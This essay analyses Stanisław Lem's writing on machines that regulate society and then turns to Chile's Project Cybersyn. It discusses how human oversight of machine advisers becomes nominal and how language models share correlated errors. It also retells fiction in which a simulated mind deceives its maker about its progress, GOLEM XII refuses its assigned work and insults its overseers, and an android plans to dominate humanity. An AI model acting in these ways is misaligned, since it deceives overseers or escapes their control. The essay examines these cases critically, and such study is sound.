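Simulation would answer one of Lem's objections, since a machine could make its early mistakes on a model instead of on millions of people. But it would not have prevented the harm from the two medicines, because nobody knew that the mutations interacted and so nobody would have included the interaction in the model.

Letting humans make the final decision is not a sufficient safeguard either. The advisers could have stopped the tooth medicine, and the machine's output had shown them the correlation, but they trusted their animal experiments and let it continue. To decide well, they would have needed to understand something that neither their scientists nor the machine understood.

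Lem's conclusion is weakest where it permits the use of machines for individual tasks. Running a steel mill is an individual economic task, and Lem began by showing that a machine running one would dismiss workers and might ruin its competitors. He gives no rule for telling harmless tasks from those that involve such decisions. When he describes how freely a society can change itself, he even says it can gradually introduce "cybernetic rulers" with limited but extensive powers in various areas. A society could hand over one area after another without ever deciding to install a ruling machine, and later in the book Lem argues that something like this will probably happen.

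## How human controllers lose control

In "Doubts and Antinomies", the last part of the chapter on machine intelligence, Lem describes how a society could lose control of its economy without installing a ruling machine. People build machines to manage production and appoint human controllers to supervise them. The controllers keep their posts but stop having any effect as the work grows more complex. Lem's antinomy, a contradiction between two conclusions that both seem to follow from sound reasoning, is that people will have to control machines they cannot control.

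Lem probably added this part after the first edition. It mentions a power failure that stopped Manhattan's lifts and underground trains "a few years ago", apparently the blackout of November 1965, and a note cites a 1966 issue of a Russian journal. The most likely date is 1967, because a library catalogue lists that year's edition as the second, "expanded" one, with 579 pages compared with 470 in the 1964 edition. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Lem, Stanisław* mentions only a revision in 1974, and "a few years ago" fits that date better, so he may have reworded the passage then. The first edition may also have had a shorter version. The 1974 text still contains his earlier rejection of a ruling machine.

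Lem begins with the critic Mortimer Taube, who complained in 1961 that writers on thinking machines treated a program's flow chart as if the machine already existed. Lem replies that engineers had since built one of the machines Taube dismissed, the perceptron, which learned to recognise letters. Taube's complaint also applies to the economic machines in Lem's own argument, since nobody had built one, but Lem is asking what would happen if they worked.

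### A theory too long to read

Lem disagrees with people who think we could follow the results of machines that surpass human thinkers, as pupils follow a geometry teacher. His reason is that the machine would create new theories, while the teacher only explains geometry that already exists. He imagines a machine that produces a theory of society in the form of equations. The theory would need a great many variables, because sometimes one person's action decides what happens in a society and sometimes the behaviour of millions does. Physicists, by contrast, can study atoms, solids and moving bodies as separate levels. Readers would also have to learn the theory's language from the beginning, unlike a biologist reading the genetic information in an egg cell, who already knows some chemistry and embryology.

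Reading would also take too long. Lem says that a bacterium would divide hundreds of times before a person finished reading its genetic text, and he was about right. The common gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* has about 4.6 million genetic letters. A person reading five letters a second without sleep would need almost eleven days, and in good conditions the bacterium would divide about 770 times in that time.

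The machine could simplify its theory, but Lem doubts that this would help. He compares the machine to a sage in a fairy tale who brings a king a library on a herd of camels, then a hundred volumes on a mule, and finally a few large books that a slave can carry, but the king finds even these too hard. Each shorter version of the theory would likewise leave something out and still be too complicated.

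Length alone is a weak reason for this pessimism. Biologists published the full genome sequence of *E. coli* in 1997 and have learned a great deal from it without anyone needing to read it from beginning to end. Computers search it and different specialists study different genes, whereas Lem's king reads alone. Lem's point about levels is better, because specialists can divide a theory between them only if its parts make sense separately. But he doesn't show that every useful simplification of a theory of society would be too hard for people to understand, and anyone can follow Ashby's reduction of an economy to boom and slump.

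### The Coordinators

Lem thought Ashby's intelligence amplifier would most likely take the form of machines that manage things, which he called Coordinators. He later said he had written about what could happen, not what would happen, but in this passage he states without reservation that such machines "will emerge and grow".

Local Coordinators would manage research and the production and distribution of goods, and others would coordinate the local ones across a country or continent. Their plans would conflict over priorities in investment, research and energy. One might allocate a river to a power station, for example, while another allocated the same water to crops. People would seem the obvious choice to settle such conflicts, but they would need machines to advise them because each decision would affect so many others. A human board would check the continental machines for a Planetary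 Coordinator, but it too would rely on machines, which would repeat the continental machines' calculations.

These advisory machines might disagree with the Coordinators or with one another. A machine has no feelings to bias it, but it must weigh conflicting needs, and nobody can set the weights in advance for every possible conflict. The machines would also search for solutions by successive approximation, partly at random. Lem compares them to chess players, whom nobody would expect to play identical games against the same opponent.

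Lem argues that if a Coordinator can consider no more variables than a person can, there is no point in building it. If it can consider more, a person cannot judge its results without another machine, in effect the Coordinator's double. The controller then merely carries tape from one machine to the other. Lem writes that the controller "is not really controlling anything; he only thinks he is." If the two machines disagree, the controller can only toss a coin, so the supreme coordinator becomes a random selection device. A third machine would not help, because someone would have to judge its results too.

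Lem gave an early description of nominal oversight, in which a person formally supervises a system but lacks the knowledge, time or power to change the outcome. His human controllers have the power to intervene but don't know when to use it.

### Checking is easier than finding

The first half of the dilemma is too strong. A machine that uses only factors a person could consider can still be worth building if it is faster or cheaper. A payroll program does sums that any clerk could do, so a company can check it by having a clerk recalculate a few wages by hand.

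Checking a result often takes less ability than finding it, contrary to what the second half assumes. The Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, concerned polynomial formulas that move points in a space. It held that if such formulas never send neighbouring points to the same place, they never send any two points to the same place. In July 2026, work by the AI system Claude Fable led to three formulas that violate it. The mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) why a blind search would have been very unlikely to find them. As many as 1,299 unwanted coefficients in an expression must all be zero, but a typical polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

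Yet anyone who knows some algebra can confirm that the formulas send three different points to (−¼, 0, 0), and a short calculation shows that they never send neighbouring points to the same place. The counterexample fits into one social media post, which made it easy for mathematicians to verify, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also confirmed it with a proof-checking program in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, which has the same date as the announcement.

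Unlike Lem's king, people then learned to understand the result. The formulas look miraculous in their original form, but Tao explained most of them in terms of multiplying simple polynomials. He still had no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for one step.

Some economic plans are just as easy to check. Suppose a Coordinator has to divide 100 tonnes of glass and 150 hours of furnace time between bottles and jars. A batch of bottles takes one tonne and two hours and is worth £5,000. A batch of jars takes one tonne and one hour and is worth £4,000. The Coordinator proposes 50 batches of each, worth £450,000 in total, and claims that no other plan is worth more.

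The controller doesn't have to try the other plans if the machine also gives her suitable prices for the glass and the furnace, here £3,000 a tonne and £1,000 an hour. At these prices, the glass and furnace time cost £5,000 for a lot of bottles and £4,000 for a lot of jars, so no plan can produce more value than the cost of the resources it uses. All the resources together cost £450,000. The machine's plan produces that much, so no other plan can be worth more.

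By the 1950s, mathematicians had proved that such prices exist for every solvable problem in which inputs and value rise in proportion to output. These are linear programming problems, a field Lem mentions in his next chapter. A real plan might have a million products, but clerks could divide the checking among themselves or use a short program that they understood.

The check works only for the figures the machine was given. If a second machine is given a value of £6,000 for a lot of jars, it will recommend 100 lots of jars and no bottles, and it can also prove that its plan is best. The controller doesn't need to toss a coin, because the plans differ only over how much jars are worth, and she may well have an opinion about that. Lem moves too quickly from a disagreement about weights, which people can settle, to one that leaves them helpless. His argument is stronger when thousands of weights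 affect one another and nobody can tell which ones caused the disagreement.

Forecasts are the hardest thing for a controller to check. She can check today whether a plan uses more glass than the country has, but not whether it will reduce the birth rate in thirty years. No amount of arithmetic would have revealed the harm from Lem's two medicines either.

### When advisers share their errors

A controller who cannot check a forecast may still learn something from a second opinion. Suppose two advisers answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 81% of cases (0.9 × 0.9) and both are wrong in 1%, so they agree in 82%. When they agree, they are right 98.8% of the time (0.81 / 0.82).

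In the other 18% of cases, exactly one of them is right. A coin toss picks the right one half the time, so the overall success rate is 90% (81% plus 9%), no better than with one adviser. The second adviser is useful only if the controller can investigate the disagreements or postpone those decisions. She could also ask a third adviser and follow the majority, which would be right 97.2% of the time.

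These figures hold only if the errors are independent. The table shows what happens if two advisers, each still right 90% of the time, make some of the same errors.

| Share of one adviser's errors that the other also makes | How often they agree | How often they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 82% | 98.8% |
| 50% | 90% | 94.4% |
| 90% | 98% | 90.8% |
| 100% | 100% | 90% |

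As the advisers become more alike, they agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. A majority vote among three advisers also becomes less reliable. If half of each adviser's errors come from a cause that misleads all three, and the rest are independent, the majority is right only 94.2% of the time.

A machine built to "double" the Coordinator, as Lem puts it, will repeat many of the Coordinator's mistakes if it uses the same data and methods. When both machines make the same mistake, they agree, and the controller sees no reason to investigate. This can be more dangerous than the case Lem mainly worried about, in which the machines disagree and the controller cannot choose between them.

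Large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and answer in words, often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models on multiple-choice tests. Two models with no publicly known connection, made by different companies, chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors. This is a problem for a controller, who would naturally choose the most accurate advisers.

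*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a majority vote of 15 models, which was right on 84.3% of the questions. The best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but the vote gave no way to tell which one. When models were wrong about a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Shared errors may not explain the whole gap, because an equal vote also gives weak models as much influence as strong ones.

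Forecasting is closer to a Coordinator's work. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made predictions on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall exactly together. For human forecasters, it is usually 0.1 to 0.3. The paper calls the three models "a single oracle with noise". *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions and found that they also shared some confident errors, but the sample is too small to show how common these are.

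None of these studies involved machines that run an economy. Engineers could also make advisers less alike by using different data and methods. A human being may be a better check than a second, similar machine, even if she is less accurate. If a person is right 70% of the time and her errors are independent of those of a machine that is right 90% of the time, they are right in 95.5% of the cases where they agree. For two such machines that share 90% of their errors, the figure is only 90.8%. But the person needs some judgement of her own. Lem's controller can only guess, so he is right half the time, and his agreement doesn't make the machine's answer any more likely to be right.

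### Why Lem calls a ban "pure fiction"

In Lem's view, a society could not avoid the problem by prohibiting any Coordinator whose results its human controllers cannot assess. He calls such a decree "pure fiction". When the economy needs more coordination, he argues, people will have to build machines that exceed human capacity. He adds that countries with different political systems will face the same need once their technology is advanced enough.

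Lem supports this by comparing a complex society to a living body, which stays alive only by keeping an enormous number of processes within narrow limits. Simple societies can survive larger swings, although these may bring hunger or an economic crisis. As a society becomes more complex, it can tolerate less deviation in any one part and needs more regulation. It also comes to depend on its own equipment. A medieval town needed only food and water, but a modern city becomes a nightmare without electricity. He also gives the example of a patient kept alive by a pacemaker, who depends on a regular supply of batteries.

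The 1965 blackout illustrates this dependence. A protective relay at a power station in Ontario disconnected a line, and the failure spread through the connected network until about 30 million people had no electricity. But a city does not therefore need a regulator nobody understands, because it can keep reserves. A hospital with its own generator can survive a power cut, and a factory with a full warehouse can survive a late delivery. Such reserves cost money, but they let a society tolerate larger fluctuations and manage with simpler regulators. Lem treats the need for ever closer coordination as inherent in development, although it results partly from a choice to save on reserves.

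People can also ban useful technologies. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, even though industries relied on them. That ban was easier to carry out than Lem's decree would be, because manufacturers could switch to substitutes and scientists could detect the banned gases in the air. To decide whether a Coordinator was too complex, an inspector would have to find out whether its controllers understood its results. The inspector could not rely on their word, because Lem's controllers sincerely believe that they are in control. Countries and companies would also gain by interpreting the rule loosely if their competitors did. Lem has good reasons to think a ban would be difficult, but they don't justify calling it fiction.

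### The adviser that is always right

At the end of the chapter, people ask machines to watch a few especially important or complicated processes, without giving orders. As society becomes more complex, the machines take over more areas until they control practically all of it. They want nothing, because they are not persons, but Lem expects people to invent a new mythology that credits them with greed for power. He compares the situation to the cave of Polyphemus in the *Odyssey*, where Odysseus tells the giant that his name is Nobody. When Polyphemus shouts that Nobody is attacking him, his neighbours do not come to help. In Lem's version nobody is attacking us either, "but this time for our own good".

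People may always have the final say. But whenever they reject the machine's advice, they will find that following it would have been better, because it was based on more factors. Lem writes that after several painful lessons, humanity could become a well-behaved child who always listens to the machine.

Sensible people would defer to a machine adviser that is much more accurate than they are. Suppose the adviser is right 99% of the time on yes-or-no questions, a person is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree in 10.8% of cases, with the adviser right in 9.9% and the person right in 0.9%. The person would therefore be wrong to overrule the adviser in eleven of every twelve disagreements. If she cannot tell in which disagreements she is right, she gets the best results by never overruling the adviser. She still has the right to decide, but it no longer affects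 what happens.

The lessons may be less clear than Lem assumes. If a government ignores the adviser and a slump follows, nobody can rerun the year to find out whether the advice would have prevented it. People might learn to trust a machine that was no better than they were, or overrule it out of pride and never learn that it was right. Advice is also better only in relation to some goal, so a person who knows much less than the adviser about raising living standards may still have good reason to reject its plan because she cares more about something else. But she needs to know what she is giving up and what else the plan will do, and in Lem's story she can learn this only from the machines.

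Lem thinks life under a black-box regulator would feel unnatural even if it went well. He asks us to imagine a person whose every cell receives the best possible instructions from a centre outside the body. The person might be strong, healthy and long-lived, but would know that neither his brain nor his body was in charge. Lem argues that living with economic forces that nobody controls is psychologically different from knowing that "electronic minders" are deciding our fate. He ends by asking, without answering, whether the weakness of a regulator that can only advise becomes our strength.

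When he rejected a ruling machine earlier in the chapter, Lem wrote that decisions should "always remain in human hands". He does not withdraw this, and he can consistently want people to decide while expecting that they won't. But his later argument undermines his alternative, in which machines would only help researchers. If nobody can read the machine's theory of society, the researchers will have to rely on its recommendations. His earlier demand covered the plan of action as well as the decision, so a controller who formally decides by approving a Coordinator's plan does not meet it.

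## Lem's stories about machines that order society

In his essays, Lem mostly treats the people under a black-box regulator as statistics, such as a birth rate or a level of unemployment. In his fiction he described the people themselves, and he thought some problems required fiction. Kobiela (2022), in *Betryzacja i etykosfera*, quotes him on a late novel. Lem felt unable to discuss its subject in the abstract way he had used in *Summa Technologiae*, and had to present it as "something that has already happened somewhere".

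### The planet of discs

The earliest of these stories, Ijon Tichy's Twenty-fourth Voyage, is older than any of the essays. It first appeared in 1954, according to Telltale Books' *The Twenty-Fourth Journey of Ion Tichy*, when Polish officials still disapproved of cybernetics. Tichy, the narrator, is a space traveller who tells tall tales in the manner of Baron Münchhausen. He lands on a planet where shiny discs lie on the ground in neat patterns, and one of the last inhabitants explains how they got there. The inhabitants' Polish name is a pun on "idiots", and the English edition calls them Phools.

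A few Phools owned all the factories. New machines replaced the workers, who lost their wages and began to starve, while the factories turned out goods nobody could buy. Philonous makes the same argument about capitalism in *Dialogues*, three years later. When Tichy suggests sharing the factories, the Phool is horrified, because their highest law lets everyone do as he likes with his own property. Their assembly, the Plenum Moronicum, instead commissioned a machine to bring perfect order without taking away anyone's freedom. The machine built a splendid palace and invited people in. It turned those who entered into discs and laid them out in patterns.

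The machine has followed its instructions exactly, since discs are far more orderly than Phools and nobody was forced to go in. Wiener had warned about machines that carry out instructions this literally. The example also illustrates Ashby's law. The easiest way to regulate a population perfectly is to stop it from doing anything, and a disc never goes hungry, quarrels or riots, so a regulator has nothing to respond to.

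The Phools consent for different reasons. The workers are starving and have nowhere better to go. The others can hardly object, because the only principle they recognise is freedom from compulsion, and the machine does not violate it. A blurb on the book-exchange site PaperBackSwap accurately describes the Phools as "docilely cooperating in their own destruction". It also calls the machine ruthless, although the machine's work does not require cruelty.

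In *Summa Technologiae*, Lem's economic regulator does harm because its measures are secret or nobody understands their effects. In the story of the Phools, the discs lie in plain view, and publicity and consent both fail as safeguards. Requiring that citizens stay alive and in their own shape would have saved the Phools, but they took that condition for granted.

### A king's adviser and a kingdom in a box

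*The Cyberiad* (1965) is a cycle of comic fables about Trurl and Klapaucius, two robots who build machines for the kings of a half-medieval universe. In one tale, Trurl builds a perfect adviser for King Mandrillion, who then uses it to get out of paying him. Trurl cannot outwit a machine he made wiser than himself, so he sends it letters that make the king suspect a plot between the machine and its maker, and the king destroys the adviser.

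Lem's essay on machines that only advise describes people who reject good advice, regret it and learn to obey. King Mandrillion, by contrast, can see that his machine's advice works but cannot tell whether the machine is loyal. Asking it would not help, because a disloyal machine of equal wisdom would give the same reassuring answers. Its wisdom makes his suspicion more reasonable, since a clever traitor is more dangerous than a stupid one. The king also has a reliable way to stop the machine, but he uses it because of false evidence from someone who could never have beaten the machine directly.

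Another tale concerns the simulations that Lem recommended in *Summa Technologiae* as an alternative to machine rule. In *The Seventh Sally or How Trurl's Own Perfection Led to No Good*, Trurl meets Excelsius, an exiled tyrant who lives alone on an asteroid and wants his throne back. Trurl refuses to restore him but builds him a tiny kingdom in a box. The tyrant rules it diligently, "beheading, rewarding", while Trurl regards its subjects as clever clockwork. As Barnouw (1979) recounts in *Science Fiction as a Model for Probabilistic Worlds*, Klapaucius convinces Trurl that he has handed sentient beings to a despot. Trurl goes back to free them, but finds that they have developed an industrial civilisation, with mushroom clouds, and shot Excelsius into orbit as a moon.

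If a model of society is so detailed that its inhabitants can suffer, the researchers' mistakes harm them. Most simulations are far too simple for this. A model made of birth rates and wages contains no one who can suffer. But Lem wanted increasingly complex models, and his "experimental training ground" would become more like Trurl's box as it improved. Trurl also cannot predict what his creation will do, although he built every part of it.

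### Prescriptions for happiness

Two other tales in the cycle are about engineering people instead of ruling them. In one, the hermit Bonhomius wants to make the universe happy with altruizine, a drug that transmits one person's feelings to everyone within fifty yards. Its inventor reasons, plausibly, that a happy man's neighbours will wish him well because they share his happiness, and will hurry to help him when he is in pain because they feel it too.

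The last step fails because the neighbours of a man with toothache want their own pain to stop, and chasing him until he is fifty-one yards away is quicker than getting him to a dentist. When Bonhomius tries the drug on an unsuspecting community, people turn on the sufferers among them. The mistake resembles that of the Phools, although no machine is involved. The drug gives everyone a strong reason to reduce the pain they feel and leaves them free to use the easiest method.

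In "In Hot Pursuit of Happiness", which Lem added to the cycle in 1971, Trurl takes a more scientific approach. He defines a unit of happiness, the hed, as the relief a person feels when a nail comes out of his boot after he has walked several miles with it. The hed would be a terrible target for a government, which could produce more heds by hurting people and then relieving their pain. Trurl then breeds miniature societies under a microscope and tries a different recipe for happiness on each, but every attempt fails. Finally, he puts a copy of his own mind into a computer to continue the research, and the copy deceives him about its progress.

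This last episode extends Lem's argument about human controllers to machines they are capable of understanding. People can lose control of these too if they use them as a reason to stop paying attention. The controller of a Coordinator is helpless because the machine considers more factors than he can. But Trurl's copy is no cleverer than Trurl, who could check its work by doing the research himself. He built the copy to avoid that research, so he has nothing to compare its reports with.

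Klapaucius accepts that constructors may ease people's troubles and help keep social mechanisms running, but he thinks attempts to program happiness end in tragedy. His distinction is nearly the same as the one Lem draws in *Summa Technologiae* between individual tasks and ruling, and it is just as hard to apply. Handing out a painkiller eases a trouble, while putting it in the water supply would be closer to a program, and many policies fall between the two.

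### The computer that would not fight

The machines in the essays have no desires and do whatever people build them to do. Lem dropped the assumption that machines do what they were built to do in *Golem XIV*, which first appeared in 1973 in a collection of introductions to imaginary books and then in an enlarged version in 1981. It consists mainly of lectures by a supercomputer, with a preface by a fictional scientist describing how the American military came to build the machine.

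The Pentagon wants an electronic strategist and spends more and more on it. Sobota (2023), in *Zwierciadło człowieczeństwa*, quotes the preface, which compares the older machines to insects, born with complete programs. The new ones resemble human beings, who have to learn how to behave and can therefore change their programs. GOLEM XII serves as chief of the general staff during a crisis in Patagonia, but refuses to work with a general after assessing his intelligence. It then insults three members of a Senate commission, and after further clashes its owners take it apart. Its successor, GOLEM XIV, has no interest in military supremacy either, and lectures to scientists on evolution and the limits of the human mind. The moral, according to the preface, is that the highest reason cannot be the lowest slave.

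As Wiener had warned, intelligence and obedience are hard to combine. GOLEM fails its owners because it finds war uninteresting, though it neither harms them nor tries to rule them. Understanding the machine would not have helped the generals much, since GOLEM XII explained its reasons clearly enough to offend a Senate commission. They could only dismantle it, and that still left them without a strategy.

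According to Sobota, Lem reassures his readers that electrocracy is no real danger, because artificial minds think too differently from people to care about power. This goes too far, because the advisory machines in *Summa Technologiae* gain control without any ambition. A machine that is indifferent to power won't try to seize it, but can still gain control if people cannot do without the machine. GOLEM is harmless in this respect mainly because it declines the work, so nobody comes to depend on it.

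Lem also wrote about a machine with the opposite character, an android in a story from *Tales of Pirx the Pilot* (1968). Pirx commands a spaceship with a partly android crew and has to judge whether androids are fit to fly. The android tells him in an anonymous letter that it has no moral principles, but that it would not commit a crime, for the same reason that it would not crack nuts with a microscope. It plans to dominate humanity. According to *Stanislaw Lem, Rationalist and Visionary* (Jarzębski, 1977), the android loses to Pirx because it reasons too logically to understand irrational behaviour. Together, the two works do not support any general rule about what intelligent machines want.

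### The ethicsphere

Lem later included his 1967 essay "The Ethics of Technology and the Technology of Ethics" in the second edition of *Dialogues*. He used "the ethics of technology" to mean the influence of technical progress on the norms a community respects. He described ethics as a loosely defined part of the rules of the "game of society".

Kobiela finds two meanings in the other half of the title, the technology of ethics. The first is a research programme to build formal models of how systems of moral norms change, which is close to the cybernetic sociology that Lem called for elsewhere. The second is a practical project to use technical devices to support moral rules, with an ideal social structure as its ultimate goal. Lem thought technology could help ethics in at least one way, by preventing evil.

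He had already imagined one way to do this in *Return from the Stars* (1961), in which an astronaut returns to Earth 127 years after he left. A compulsory procedure called betrization alters everyone's brain in early life. It reduces aggressive drives by 80 to 88% and the willingness to risk one's own life by 87%. Only 18% of treated people can bring themselves to stage a murder on a dummy, and only if they are absolutely certain it is a dummy. The astronaut finds a peaceful society without passion, serious culture or dangerous expeditions. Kobiela objects that most of these losses come from the disappearance of risk-taking, which Lem built into the procedure. A treatment that removed only aggression might avoid much of the criticism.

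In *Observation on the Spot* (1982), Lem imagined a society that changes the environment rather than the brain. Tichy visits Luzania, a rich country on the planet Entia, whose inhabitants have filled their surroundings with microscopic logic devices, known in English as "quickies". Together these form the ethicsphere, in which moral rules are supposed to work like laws of physics. The director of the institute responsible for it asks Tichy to slap him. When Tichy swings, his jacket sleeve goes rigid. He takes off the jacket, and his shirt begins to stiffen too. He strips to the waist and tries again, but his feet slide apart and he falls.

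The quickies have to recognise harmful acts and neutralise them. They detect an attack by the attacker's physical signs, such as adrenaline in the blood, tensing muscles and a change in the skin's electric charge, and by fear in the likely victim. Lem believed such a system could learn to tell a boxing match from an assault with increasing accuracy. He had been much more sceptical about Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which must obey a law against harming people. In a passage that Sobota quotes, he argued that a robot with very strong moral safeguards would usually freeze, because almost every action in a complicated situation carries some ethical risk. Its builder would end up loosening the safeguards.

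The ethicsphere avoids this paralysis because it only has to detect whether somebody is about to suffer physical harm, not weigh the distant consequences of a policy. It therefore fails to prevent a great deal of harm, since Luzanians can still insult and torment one another in words. Kobiela concludes that the ethicsphere has more to do with safety than with ethics. The quickies also cushion collisions, break down poisons and prevent disease, and they have no access to the intentions that make an act good or bad.

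The director can explain what triggers the quickies, but he does not control what they do moment to moment. They copy and improve themselves, and they act together far too quickly for anyone to approve each decision. The ethicsphere consists almost entirely of the reflexes that Lem, in *Dialogues*, had found missing from planned economies. It responds immediately, without waiting for reports from officials who may lie. The ethicsphere thus avoids the main faults of central planning, but Lem's other objection still applies, that people want to make important choices for themselves. It may even make this problem worse, because citizens cannot petition the quickies in their clothes as they could a ministry.

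Luzanians have lost the ability to hurt anyone and face little real danger. They also have little useful work, because the quickies produce whatever they need and make better art than their artists. Members of a protest movement try to injure people to prove that it is possible. Others take holidays in neighbouring Kurdlandia because it has no quickies, although it is a poor and oppressive state where most citizens have to live inside huge marsh animals. Some Luzanians kidnap Tichy and try to kill him because he comes from another planet and the quickies are not used to him.

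In *The Philosophy of Chance*, a theoretical work that he later revised to discuss the novel, Lem called Luzania a "synthetically incapacitated" society. Its people behave well because of outside pressure rather than a morality they have internalized. A computer in the novel that simulates the philosopher Bertrand Russell compares the ethicsphere to an enormous number of invisible straitjackets. Kobiela is not fully convinced, because a prison takes away freedom, whereas the ethicsphere only makes harmful acts ineffective. This argument works well for someone who wants to slap a director, but less well for a mountaineer, who threatens nobody else and for whom danger is part of the appeal. Lem expected people to lose interest in climbing if they could not fall.

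Another speaker in the novel asks whether it isn't better that nobody can make anyone into a lampshade, an allusion to the Nazi camps. The speaker says that some people will be miserable if they cannot make others suffer, and that they should be left to their misery. Lem had hidden in Lwów during the German occupation because of his Jewish origins, and he took the argument seriously. He found synthetic goodness "highly suspect", but he did not think anyone could decide in the abstract whether such protection was worth having. He had rejected machine regulation of society as a whole, but he left open whether a system that prevents violence and otherwise lets people run their own affairs would be acceptable.

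### What Lem was satirising

Some of the satire is plainly about communism. In another part of *The Cyberiad*, robots generate their own electricity by rubbing themselves, until a scholar named Malapusticus Pandemonius persuades them to connect themselves in series instead of in parallel. He promises that when one robot rubs, all the others will receive current. Lem.pl's *Tale of the Three Storytelling Machines of King Genius* (2015) identifies him as Karl Marx, disguised to get past the censor, and the experiment ends in "chaos and carnage". The electrical joke is accurate, since a break anywhere in a series circuit puts out every lamp, while lamps in parallel work independently. A robot also has less reason to rub if others will supply the current. Philonous criticises the same weak motives and excessive dependence in *Dialogues*, and neither requires a machine in charge.

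The same reading does not fit the Phools. Jarzębski counts their story among Lem's "gorgeous political satires", but the law that destroys them protects private property, and a Polish censor in 1954 could take it as an attack on capitalism. *Observation on the Spot*, which Lem described as an allegory of East and West, mocks both sides. Its oppressive state and its consumer paradise are on the same planet.

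In the essay *Memoirs Found in a Bathtub* (1984), Rothfork argues that Lem's real target is faith in technique, the habit of perfecting methods after everyone has forgotten their purpose. The essay is named after Lem's 1961 novel, in which an agent wanders through a sealed military headquarters looking for his mission and finds only codes that refer to other codes. The novel's preface mocks a lost religion devoted to the god "Kap-Eh-Taahl", but Rothfork reasons that if capitalism were the only target, Lem would probably have offered another system in its place. This argument is weak because satirists often attack one thing without recommending another. Stronger support for Rothfork's reading is that nobody in the headquarters seems to know its purpose. Jarzębski finds several layers in the novel, including a satire on secret services, a society in which information no longer flows, and a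 person's search for meaning.

Barnouw blames the wish for perfection. In her reading, Trurl and Klapaucius want instant and final solutions to complicated social problems. They are sure they know what happiness is and think they only need to work out how to produce it. They cannot accept that a complex society will always do something unexpected. This describes the two constructors well and also covers Bonhomius. It fits the Phools less well, because their machine, judged by its own logic, does nothing unpredictable and gives them the perfect order they asked for.

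The critics disagree partly because they base their arguments on different works. The closest thing to a common target in these works is people's confidence that they have stated what they want. The Phools ask for order, Bonhomius for sympathy and the Luzanians for safety. All of them get what they asked for, along with consequences nobody had thought to rule out. This can happen to factory owners as easily as to planners.

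A story can refute a general claim with a single example. Someone who believes that a government can do no harm if it never uses force has to explain what went wrong for the Phools, however unlikely their machine is. But it cannot show how often such things happen. Lem chose to make all of Trurl's miniature societies fail, and GOLEM has no interest in power because the preface says so. Barnouw calls such fiction "non-assertive" because it explores possible behaviour without claiming that people will behave that way. Kobiela applies a stricter test and treats the two novels as thought experiments, in which the results should follow from the assumptions about the technology. The novels fall short of this test because Lem changed other things besides the technology. Luzanians may be discontented because of the ethicsphere or because they have nothing to do.

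In a late essay about a bossy undershirt, Lem saw partial confirmation of his idea of the ethicsphere in research on clothes that could monitor the wearer's health or suggest how to behave. He wrote that he would do without such clothing himself, because it would be hard to say where an undershirt's gentle suggestion became compulsion. The research confirmed that engineers could put sensors in a shirt, but it provided no evidence about whether people who wore such shirts would end up like the Luzanians.

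## Project Cybersyn in Chile, 1971–1973

In November 1971, the year Lem published Trurl's experiments with happiness, Stafford Beer flew to Santiago to help manage Chile's industry. President Salvador Allende wanted to make the country socialist while keeping its elections, civil liberties and rule of law, and his government was taking over companies faster than it could learn to run them. Over the next two years, Beer and a team of Chilean and British engineers built parts of Project Cybersyn, a system meant to collect figures from the factories every day, pick out those that indicated trouble and send them to somebody who could act.

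### The invitation

The idea came from Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer who held the third-highest post in CORFO, the state development corporation. Medina (2006), in *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation*, traces his interest to 1962, when the director of Chile's steel industry hired Beer's consulting firm. Beer thought the journey too long and sent a team instead. The team later employed students, including Flores, who went on to read Beer's books.

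CORFO had no experience of managing the country's main industries. By the end of 1971, according to Medina's *How to Manage a National Economy*, the state ran 12 of Chile's 20 largest companies and had nationalised more than 150 enterprises. Fewer than a quarter of the firms it expropriated in Allende's first year had been on its list of firms to nationalise, partly because workers sometimes seized factories without waiting for the government. The coalition parties divided the jobs of the new state managers, called interventors, equally among themselves. Many interventors were competent, but some were unqualified or corrupt, and some workers refused to obey a manager from another party.

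Flores wrote to Beer in July 1971, asking how to apply cybernetics to the nationalised companies. Beer replied that he would give up any of his consulting contracts for the chance to take part. They met at Beer's club in London and talked in a mixture of French, English and Latin. Beer charged $500 a day and made 11 trips to Chile, each lasting about two weeks.

On 12 November Beer explained the plan to Allende, who had trained as a pathologist and easily followed his comparisons with the nervous system. Allende insisted that the system be "decentralising, worker-participative, and anti-bureaucratic". When Beer reached the top level of his diagram, which he had reserved for the president, Allende said, "At last, el pueblo" (the people). This story comes from Beer and his translator. It leaves open who would be in charge, because Allende often equated his own leadership with the rule of the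 people.

### The viable system model

Beer called a system viable if it can survive in a changing environment. He believed that all such systems, living or not, have the same five functions, which he derived from the human nervous system. The table shows how these functions applied to a nationalised company and to state industry as a whole.

| Function | In one company | In state industry |
|---|---|---|
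| System 1 does the basic work | Individual plants | CORFO's committees for sectors such as textiles |
| System 2 carries information | Reports on output, materials and attendance | Telex network and computer centre |
| System 3 keeps daily operations running | Director of operations | CORFO's general management |
| System 4 plans ahead and brings in senior managers when necessary | Development office | Operations room and economic simulator |
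| System 5 decides the overall direction | Interventor | CORFO's senior management |

A plant that stays within its limits runs itself. If something goes seriously wrong, the director of operations has a certain time to fix it before the people responsible for planning and policy hear about it. Most Chilean companies had no development office, so they would have had to create one.

Beer wanted this arrangement because of the law of requisite variety. A few senior managers cannot have a response ready for everything that may go wrong in a hundred plants, but the people in the plants can deal with most of it themselves. Lem had found that central planning lacked reflexes. In Beer's model, the plants serve as the economy's reflexes, and the senior managers serve as its brain, dealing with the problems the plants cannot handle.

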